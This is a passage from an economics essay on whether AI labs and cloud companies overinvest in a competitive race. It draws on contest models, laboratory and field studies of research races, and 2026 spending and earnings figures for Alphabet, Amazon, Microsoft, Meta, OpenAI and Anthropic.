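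In the patent-race models too, a firm has less reason to hurry if its rivals can copy whatever it finds. Copying could leave society with too little research in those models, whereas in Gan's model it prevents too much. Gan notes that in practice labs would publish with a delay and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, but publishing could make deliberate misuse easier, which might cancel some of the benefit.

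### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then set κ, the strength of the contest, to match that assumption rather than measuring κ directly. At that speed, a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75%, and the model attributes the rest to the contest. Anything else that makes labs hurry, such as overconfident investors or executives who think the danger is small, would therefore be counted as part of the contest.

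The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an input, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan presents it as the upper end of a range. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff and would probably be higher if they were.

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that takeoff under the rule would last about 48 months, much longer than 18 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs go faster than the assumed speed, so the contest is not needed to explain it.

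The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest is removed first. Removing it first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction to the common rule's 6%. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%.

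The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. In the baseline, the contest makes the hurdle 11 times as high and the hazard externality makes it three times as high, for a combined factor of 33. Removing one force leaves a much lower hurdle for the other to multiply, so each force accounts for more of the reduction when Gan removes it first. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest raises the hurdle by a factor of only 2.3, less than the externality does. The contest's share of the reduction is then 69% or 20%, depending on the order.

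Other assumptions matter less for the direction of the results. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule still lengthens the period, to 84 months, and cuts the risk to 4%. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose to put half their computing power into research, but they race even harder if κ keeps its baseline value.

Safety research gets the same 5% share in all of these cases, which could make racing look worse than it is, so Gan also tried 25% for every lab. The racing labs responded by putting all their remaining computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule.

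The choice of benchmark is a larger problem with treating 69 months as the right length for a takeoff. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out what users would gain from better AI, which makes it too slow for society, and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, which makes it too fast. Labs in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't agree to slow down and then punish a rival that breaks the agreement, as the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can.

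Better evidence on κ would help most. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. Gan's figures for a 25% chance of catastrophe imply that the same head start would multiply those odds by only about 1.1. Records of the business that labs have gained by releasing a better model first, and of how long they kept it, could show which multiplier is more accurate.

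## Laboratory experiments on races

Economists can rarely tell how far a real company's spending is from equilibrium, because they have to guess what the company thinks the prize is worth and how much its spending improves its chances of winning. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both, and so can calculate the equilibrium and measure how much participants spend above it. Equilibrium spending already uses up part of the prize's value, so any spending above it adds to the waste that contest models predict.

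### How much people overspend

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's contest in 1989, with pairs of people competing for 8 dollars. In equilibrium, each person would spend 2 dollars, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveyed 30 such experiments. Participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them, by between 10% and 256%, and the median excess was 72%. In several experiments, the average participant lost money.

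If the three firms in the earlier contest for a prize of 90 each overspent by 72%, each would spend about 34 instead of 20. Together they would spend 103 to win 90, so each would expect to lose about 4 instead of earning 10.

People also overspend more when they have more rivals. One experiment in Sheremeta's survey compared contests with two, four and nine players, who overspent by 30%, 61% and 230%. Combined with Tullock's formula, these figures give the share of the prize that the players used up:

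| Number of players | Share used up in equilibrium | Share used up in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 293% |

When each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, a firm that sees its rivals overspending should cut back. If two of the three firms each spend 34 on the prize of 90, the third does best to spend about 10, which earns it a little over 1 on average. If it matches them, it loses about 4 on average. The AI executives recommend the opposite, and their advice makes sense only if outspending rivals improves a firm's chances by more than it does in this contest.

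People don't overspend in every kind of contest. Sheremeta notes that average effort is close to the predicted level in tournaments where the highest output wins and output depends on both effort and luck.

### Mistakes, love of winning and rank

The simplest explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. Experimenters usually give each player an allowance, and a confused player who picks an amount at random will spend more if the allowance is bigger. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is 22.5 each. Players with an allowance of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with 40 spent 21.0. But Chowdhury and Marini (2024) report that in the survey's 30 contests, overspending rises with the allowance up to a point and then falls.

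Mistakes also cost little and are hard to notice. If one of the three firms in the earlier example doubles its spending from 20 to 40 while the others stay at 20, its expected profit falls only from 10 to 5. A player who learns only whether they won or lost could take many rounds to notice the difference. Players overspend less when they receive a share of the prize in proportion to their spending instead of a chance at the whole prize. AI companies that divide a market may therefore overspend less than companies that expect one winner.

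Some people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of one experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40% paid something to win it. These people had also tended to spend more on the real prizes. Some of them may have been confused, though, or felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

A third explanation is that people care about doing better than others. A player who wants to finish ahead of a rival can gain from spending that loses money, as long as the rival loses more. In one study that Sheremeta cites, 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about their relative earnings.

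### From small stakes to company budgets

Most participants in contest experiments are students playing for a few dollars, so the 72% figure can't be applied directly to AI companies. Higher stakes give a company reason to hire analysts and check its calculations, which should reduce simple mistakes. Higher stakes would do less to restrain an executive who badly wants to win, especially if shareholders bear most of the losses.

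Companies also have boards, and some evidence suggests that deciding together reduces overspending. Sheremeta and Zhang found that teams of two spent 25% less than individuals. Taking 25% off the median result would still leave spending 29% above equilibrium. But a board may restrain spending less than a teammate would if it depends on the chief executive for its information.

Participants who had earned their allowance in an earlier task spent less than those who got it free. If companies behave similarly, a lab funded by eager investors will spend less carefully than a company using its own profits. Investors can cut off a firm that keeps losing, which doesn't happen in these experiments, but in a boom they may reward it for growing faster.

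Players usually spend less as they gain experience, though typically still more than the equilibrium amount. AI companies get less practice because they can't repeat the same race. They also don't know the size of the prize or the rule that decides who gets it, both of which laboratory participants learn at the start. Companies could therefore make larger errors than participants do, by spending either too much or too little. If they overspend relative to equilibrium, the AI race will waste more than models with rational firms predict.

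### Laggards who stay in the race

According to the theory of races, firms compete hardest when they are level, and a firm that falls clearly behind eases off or quits. Experiments support the first prediction better than the second.

Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tests the model from Harris and Vickers's paper of the same title. Contrary to the model, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Level rivals invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but people generally invested more as they made progress, so rivalry may not have been the reason.

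Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races that have no fixed end and offer a series of prizes. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether rivals keep competing or one becomes entrenched as the leader, but participants responded much less to such changes than the theory predicts. An earlier version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that one player tended to become entrenched in three of the four set-ups, that investment was highest when rivals were close, and that participants overinvested on average.

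The clearest numbers come from *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), in which 94 participants each ran ten races against changing opponents. The first player in a race to collect 16 units of knowledge won 20 points (5 Canadian dollars). In each round, a player could buy one unit for 0.2 points, two for 0.8, or none. If both players bought something, each received an extra unit, which represented what firms learn from each other.

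In equilibrium, level players both buy two units. A player who is two or more units behind buys nothing, and the leader relaxes and buys one unit at a time. The participants were much more stubborn:

| Units between the players | Followers who bought nothing | Followers who bought two units | Leaders who bought two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

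The gap had to reach four units before most followers bought nothing. Despite followers' persistence, players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

Kassab and Xie also measured how much of the best possible joint payoff the two players lost. In long races, players who started level lost 27%, less than the 38% predicted in equilibrium. When one player started two units ahead, they lost 20%, although the predicted loss was zero. Both losses were closer to the predictions in short races, and players' choices also moved closer to equilibrium with practice.

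A moderate lead by one AI lab might therefore slow the race less than the preemption models imply. AI labs that are behind also have more reason to keep competing than these participants had, because they can often sell a second-best model.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let players go faster by taking more risk, which none of the experiments above allowed. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people with an average age of about 28.

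In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

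Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows the points each player could expect under three simple patterns of play and compares equilibrium with what people did. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each in every group.

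| Maximum risk | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 109 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 49 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 12 | 0% | 56% |

The equilibria come from a simplified game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two in which a player copies the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe are not in equilibrium, because one of them could choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that one choice would carry a risk of less than 7%. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe.

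People were therefore more cautious than the theory predicts at the two lower levels of risk and far less cautious at the highest. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% reduced unsafe choices by about a third of a standard deviation. Raising it further to 90% had no detectable effect, although the researchers had predicted one before collecting the data. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices.

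After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. In the strongest, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But this may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the estimate falls from 1.9 times to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance when the analysis allows for lasting differences between pairs.

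The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 34% higher for each step behind. This result is barely significant, and only when the analysis accounts for the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. In this game a player can fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from a player's taste for risk.

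Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many of the unsafe choices competition caused. It also leaves out the shared danger in Tan's model and in *Racing to Ruin*, because a player who lost the race was safe from any setback. It does show that many people will take a large private risk to win, at least when they have only a few pounds to lose.

### When rivals can talk or make a deal

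Communication greatly reduces spending in contests. Sheremeta describes experiments where two rivals, or two rival teams, could talk to each other and usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, one player could pay the other not to compete, and participants learned to avoid the contest this way even without a binding contract. Pairs also often let a coin toss decide the winner, even when one player was stronger or when the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway.

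Such agreements are easier for two people in a laboratory than for AI companies. In the laboratory, each player can see at once whether the other has kept the deal, and no third player can take advantage of their restraint. Competition law would also forbid many agreements between companies to spend less, because customers could pay more as a result.

Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those in races where one started ahead, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. If labs behave the same way, an agreement to slow down will be most likely to break down when they think a decisive breakthrough is close.

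## Field studies of races in other industries

Scientists and companies have more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments on races, and they have reputations to protect, but it is much harder to tell how they would have behaved without a rival. Economists have estimated this in a few fields, and the best measurements of how racing affects the quality of work come from biology.

### Rushed protein structures

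Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. They submit the structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted its structure. The archive also scores the quality of each structure, using measures such as the level of detail in the data and how well the structure fits data that the team set aside as a check. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to study 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

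Hill and Stein measured how attractive each project was by predicting how often other scientists would cite it in its first three years. They based the prediction only on what biologists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough and explains about 18% of the variation in citation ranks.

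Attractive projects (those at the 90th percentile of the prediction) ended in a close race about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for unattractive ones (at the 10th percentile). In a close race, a second team had already submitted the same structure when the winner's came out. Biologists also finished attractive projects sooner and did them less well:

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality, in standard deviations |
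|---|---|---|
| Attractive against unattractive projects | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, minus the difference found among groups with little reason to race | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins against those of other species | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

The quality gap in the first row might arise only because the most interesting proteins are harder to solve, but controlling for a protein's size and complexity shrinks the gap by just a tenth. The second row is a better test because it compares ordinary labs with publicly funded consortia, which aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The quality of the consortia's structures also fell somewhat for more interesting proteins, but the consortia spent longer on those proteins, while ordinary labs spent less time on them. The two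 groups did equally good work on proteins that interested few people. The third row relies on human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses but are no more complex than other proteins.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked some structural biologists to imagine a project that almost certainly had a rival and others to imagine one that almost certainly didn't. Those who imagined a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only slightly fewer checks. The drop was 3.4% overall and 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments or running extra ones. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists responded, and some may not have wanted to admit to cutting corners. But a survey of 8,237 scientists in several fields gave similar results.

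A race can lower the quality of work even when it isn't winner-take-all. Biologists rushed even though coming second still had considerable value. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the losers of these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

### The cost of doing the work again

Drug designers need precise structures, and about 35% of those from ordinary labs fall short of a common standard for resolution. Hill and Stein estimate that improved versions by later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

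Improving a protein structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again, which costs about $120,000. Biologists have repeated between 18,963 and 54,816 structures, depending on what counts as a repeat, at a total cost since 1971 of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The upper figure includes repeats that didn't improve quality. Even the lower one attributes every repeat to racing, though better equipment would probably have prompted some of them anyway. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a first version sooner or adds the harm from waiting years for a good one.

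Structural biologists once had an informal custom to prevent this waste. When a team had crystallised a protein, other teams usually left that team to solve the structure. Teams still competed to crystallise proteins, a stage where luck matters and several attempts are useful, but the team that succeeded could take its time over the careful work that followed. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

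This is the closest measured parallel to an AI lab that skimps on safety work to release a model first. The biologists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their work, and a model's safety is much harder to score. But unlike the biologists, AI labs have paying customers, who may punish some kinds of carelessness.

A protein structure also stays useful for decades, so another team may find it worthwhile to redo a poor one. A lab may replace an AI model within a year, and then nobody has much reason to finish the checks on the old one. The lab can be more careful with the next model, but that won't undo any harm the old one has caused.

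### Drug companies that did not match each other's budgets

Drug research looks like a natural setting for a race, because a patent on a new molecule keeps out copies for years. In the simplest kind of race, each company would spend more when its rivals did. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal records of individual research programmes from ten large drug companies, and found that one company's investment was only weakly related to that of the others after allowing for outside events that affected them all.

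These companies' research was also more productive when their rivals' research had gone well, whereas in a winner-take-all race a rival's discovery leaves less to find. Cockburn and Henderson took this as evidence of extensive knowledge spillovers and concluded that the more extreme predictions of rent dissipation probably describe the industry poorly. They could not say whether the industry did too much or too little research, because they had no measure of the benefits to society.

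Rivalry may drive spending even though the link between firms' budgets is weak. Cockburn and Henderson acknowledged that strategic rivals can behave in many different ways, and Tullock's contest provides an example. In equilibrium, two firms competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If one raised its spending to 30, the other's best response would be to spend 24.8. An economist who compared their budgets would see almost no reaction, even though both firms spend money only because they are competing.

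The evidence of spillovers is therefore more informative, though a scientific advance that helped every company could produce the same pattern.

A drug company also loses less by being late than an AI lab does. A successful drug can earn money for ten years or more, so a three-month delay takes away only a small part of its selling life. If an AI model will be replaced by a better one within a year, the same delay could take away a quarter or more of its selling life.

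### Business stealing against knowledge spillovers

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American companies to separate knowledge spillovers from business stealing. They treated two firms as close in technology if they patented in the same fields, and as close in the market if they sold the same kinds of product. A maker of car batteries and a maker of phones, for instance, may learn from each other without competing for customers.

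A study of 705 firms found that spillovers outweighed business stealing, so research brought society at least twice the return it brought the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated the return at 58% for society and 14% for the firm, compared with 55% and 21% in the earlier study.

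Their formulas also show where each return comes from. The table gives the yearly return on an extra $100 of accumulated research:

| Source of the return | To the firm | To society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own extra output | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Business taken from rivals | $10.10 | – |
| Extra output of firms with similar technology | – | $54.20 |
| Total | $13.60 | $57.70 |

About three quarters of the firm's return on research is business stealing, which means it comes at the expense of rivals. This strongly supports one part of race theory. But the research is still worth about four times as much to society as to the firm, because other firms learn so much from it.

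The exact figures depend on the simplifying assumptions that all firms are the same size and equally connected, and that half of the value rivals lose comes from lost sales rather than lower prices. Lucking and colleagues also used changes in tax credits to check whether the research itself caused the effects. This cut the estimated benefit of spillovers to firms' market value by two thirds, but slightly raised the estimated benefit to their productivity, on which the return to society depends.

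Another approach gives a similar answer. The American think tank ITIF (2021) describes an estimate, co-authored by the economist Lawrence Summers, that each dollar of American research brings society $5 on average. But Loury's test depends on the return from the last dollar spent, not the average return.

Other evidence suggests more racing than Cockburn and Henderson found. Bloom and colleagues compared three high-tech industries and found the strongest business stealing in drugs, perhaps because drug companies develop close variants of each other's products. In the later data, firms raised their own research relative to sales by about 0.5% when their market rivals did 10% more research. This response was absent before 1995 and grew afterwards.

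These estimates are hard to apply to AI capital expenditure because they measure research. Research results can stay useful to society long after they no longer give their discoverer an advantage, whereas competitors learn very little from a chip, and it is soon out of date. AI companies' spending on chips and buildings could therefore take just as much business from rivals while producing much smaller spillovers. The estimates also leave out any danger to third parties.

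Estimating AI's spillovers from today's share prices would be risky too. Between 1995 and 2004, spillovers seemed to add about 48% more to firms' market value than in the late 1980s, and business stealing seemed to do less harm. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm during the dot-com boom, and the estimates later returned to their earlier levels.

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

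When a race produces physical capacity rather than knowledge, investors can lose heavily while users benefit. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies, many of which planned to compete for the same traffic. Share prices then collapsed, and companies abandoned many planned lines. But passengers and shippers gained a national network, and many of its lines carried trains for more than a century.

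American railways did better at first. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate that railway capital returned 15% a year up to 1860, including indirect returns. Later, capacity caught up with demand, competition reduced profits and many companies went bankrupt.

Telecom companies went through a similar cycle much faster when they laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. According to Narayanan and Kapur, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, or nearly sixfold a year. Traffic that doubled every year would have grown only 128-fold in that time. Prices crashed, and telecom companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. Two of the best-known network owners, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Internet companies and their users then had cheap capacity for years.

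Neither the growth in capacity nor the fall in share prices measures waste directly. Much of the growth in capacity came from better equipment at the ends of the cables, which let each fiber carry far more data. A fall in share prices partly reverses earlier optimism, so it can be much larger than what companies spent on cable nobody needed.

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from racing. *The AI investment race* attributes booms like these to both exuberance about a new technology and competition for its revenues. In a pure race, a firm does worse if it alone cuts spending. But a telecom company that went bankrupt after building too much would probably have done better by building less, whatever its rivals did. This suggests that at least part of the loss came from overestimating demand.

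Narayanan and Kapur studied six capital-intensive industries and found that those who build infrastructure rarely capture much of the value it creates. Airlines, for example, typically keep only 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit. The exceptions were cloud computing, where customers find it hard to switch providers, and chip manufacturing, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. However, they note that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar mainly blames regulation for the low profits of railway, electricity and telecom companies. If Kshirsagar is right, AI companies could keep more of the value they create for as long as governments don't regulate their prices.

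### Why asset life matters after a bust

AI infrastructure differs most from railways and fibre in how long the assets last. Suppose new capacity stands idle for three years until demand catches up. A fibre cable that lasts 30 years loses a tenth of its useful life. Now suppose an AI company spends $60 of every $100 on servers that last five years and $40 on buildings that last 40 years. Alphabet divides its spending between servers and buildings in roughly this proportion, excluding networking equipment. The servers lose $36 in value and the buildings $3, for a total of $39 per $100 spent, almost four times the loss on the cable.

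Switching the servers off would do little to preserve their value, because they lose value mainly when newer chips can do the same work for less. After an AI crash, users would inherit buildings, power connections and whatever the labs had learned, but cheap computing power might not last nearly as long as cheap bandwidth did.

A surplus of short-lived assets harms the surviving companies for less time. Surplus chips disappear within a few years if companies stop buying more, whereas an unnecessary railway line can take traffic from its neighbour for decades.

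### How there can be too much racing and too little research

An industry can suffer from rent dissipation and still do too little research, because rent dissipation concerns competitors' losses and the case for more research rests on the benefits to everyone. The biologists' races wasted money on repeated work, but this doesn't mean society should spend less on biology.

A particular race can still be wasteful even if the average investment is not. In the 2019 estimates, the firm gains $10.10 from business stealing, while other firms gain $54.20 from spillovers. If a project produced less than a fifth of the usual spillovers, the firm's return would exceed society's, giving it an incentive to overinvest. Spending on fishing boats and high-speed trading links probably produces spillovers this low, since rivals compete largely for fish or trading profits that would exist anyway.

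AI labs probably do both kinds of work. When three labs train similar models at the same time, the third teaches the others little, and much of its reward is customers taken from them. A lab that discovers a better training method benefits every competitor that can copy it. Published safety research attracts few customers, so its spillovers should be even larger relative to the business it wins. The same lab could therefore spend too much on matching its rivals' models and too little on making its own safe.

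## What AI companies' accounts show about spending and profit

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the figures from the companies' reports and earnings calls. The four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

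| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | about +30% | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

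Microsoft's spending plan was $175 billion in July. It fell by $5 billion only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

### Less cash and more outside money

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Over the latest twelve months, the four companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive.

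Alphabet's accounts show that a very profitable company can spend more cash than its operations bring in. It earned $26.2 billion for its shareholders in the quarter, but its capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and made no buybacks.

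Alphabet's free cash flow understates its financial strength because unsold chips, tax payments and other short-term items absorbed $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion positive.

Much of Alphabet's spending on the AI race has not yet been deducted from its reported profit, though, because the company spreads the cost of equipment over several years. It charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation in a quarter when it spent $51.4 billion. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years. A year of spending at the third-quarter rate would add roughly $22 billion to annual depreciation for this equipment alone, compared with a current total of about $33 billion a year for all its assets.

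In January, *Financing the AI boom* estimated that private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related firms. It projected that these loans would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. It also warned that selling new shares might be too slow and expensive. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

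### Commitments that outlast the forecasts

Capital expenditure leaves out what companies have promised to pay later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of these run past 2031. Together, the commitments and obligations are more than five times Alphabet's expected capital expenditure for 2026, though they also cover energy and goods for resale. Meta will own only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

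Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026. But it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion of that, or 70%. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

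Anthropic's accounts also give some idea of what underinvesting costs. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. It didn't disclose how much more, but if the premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, or a tenth of its revenue.

A firm can more easily survive paying such a premium for a few quarters than paying $441 billion for capacity it doesn't need. On these figures, the executives' claim that underinvesting is the greater risk looks doubtful for Anthropic. However, the accounts don't include the business Anthropic lost because it had too little capacity, which could be the larger cost.

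### Two labs with very different results

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter as demand for its newer models and business products picked up. OpenAI's losses also grew. The figures below come from OpenAI's investor documents and a filing by Anthropic with the US securities regulator.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
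|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating result | about +$2.2 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Combined revenue | $18.3 billion | $27.0 billion |
| Combined adjusted result | about −$7.9 billion | about −$8.4 billion |

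"Adjusted" means the companies left out some costs, mainly the shares they give to employees. These shares cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without such adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, partly because of a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

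The two labs' combined revenue grew by $8.7 billion in three months, but their combined loss still widened slightly. This is roughly what contest theory predicts when rivals pay to enlarge a market and compete for shares of it. However, some of the spending is for models that will earn money later, and one quarter's results can't show whether they will earn enough.

The labs' own forecasts may not help much in judging their finances either. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before.

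### Racing or serving customers

AI companies' accounts offer only indirect signs of rent dissipation. They record the spending, but most of the prize lies in future profits, which nobody can observe.

Falling free cash flow is weak evidence of a race, because any company that builds ahead of its revenue runs down its cash, even if it has no rivals. The four companies' simultaneous increases in planned spending are only slightly stronger evidence, because rivals would also raise their plans together if they all saw the same surge in orders.

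Price competition is better evidence of rivalry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut prices to win business customers. But $600 million is less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, and some price cuts pass on lower costs. Meta, for instance, expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

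The signs of real demand are stronger. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year, Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and Google Cloud grew 103%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Google Cloud had more than $500 billion of unfilled signed orders by the summer, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), a report on Alphabet's second-quarter results.

However, some of this demand comes from the race itself. Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud now total about $121 billion. If Google counted all of that in a backlog of $500 billion, one lab would account for nearly a quarter of it. A lab that rents chips to train a model because its rivals are training one looks like any other customer in a cloud company's accounts. The cloud company has a buyer, but that buyer may not earn enough from its own customers to cover its orders.

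One way to tell whether new computing capacity serves unmet demand or takes business from rivals would be to see how much rivals' sales rise when one supplier runs short. Suppose late deliveries leave Microsoft with $1 billion less computing power to sell. If Amazon and Google sell $900 million more as a result, the missing capacity would mostly have taken business from them. If they sell only $100 million more, it would mostly have served customers who otherwise went without.

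This test will become useful only once a supplier has spare capacity, because sold-out rivals have nothing extra to sell. Economists would also need to know what the labs use their computing power for, because training capacity could fail the test for the labs even if it passes for cloud providers.

### Who keeps the profit

High spending by AI companies is income for their suppliers, so a race can eliminate the AI companies' profits while the industry as a whole remains profitable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe these companies as squeezed between customers who can switch immediately and suppliers with monopolies. They expect most of the gains to go to chip makers and to businesses that learn to use AI well.

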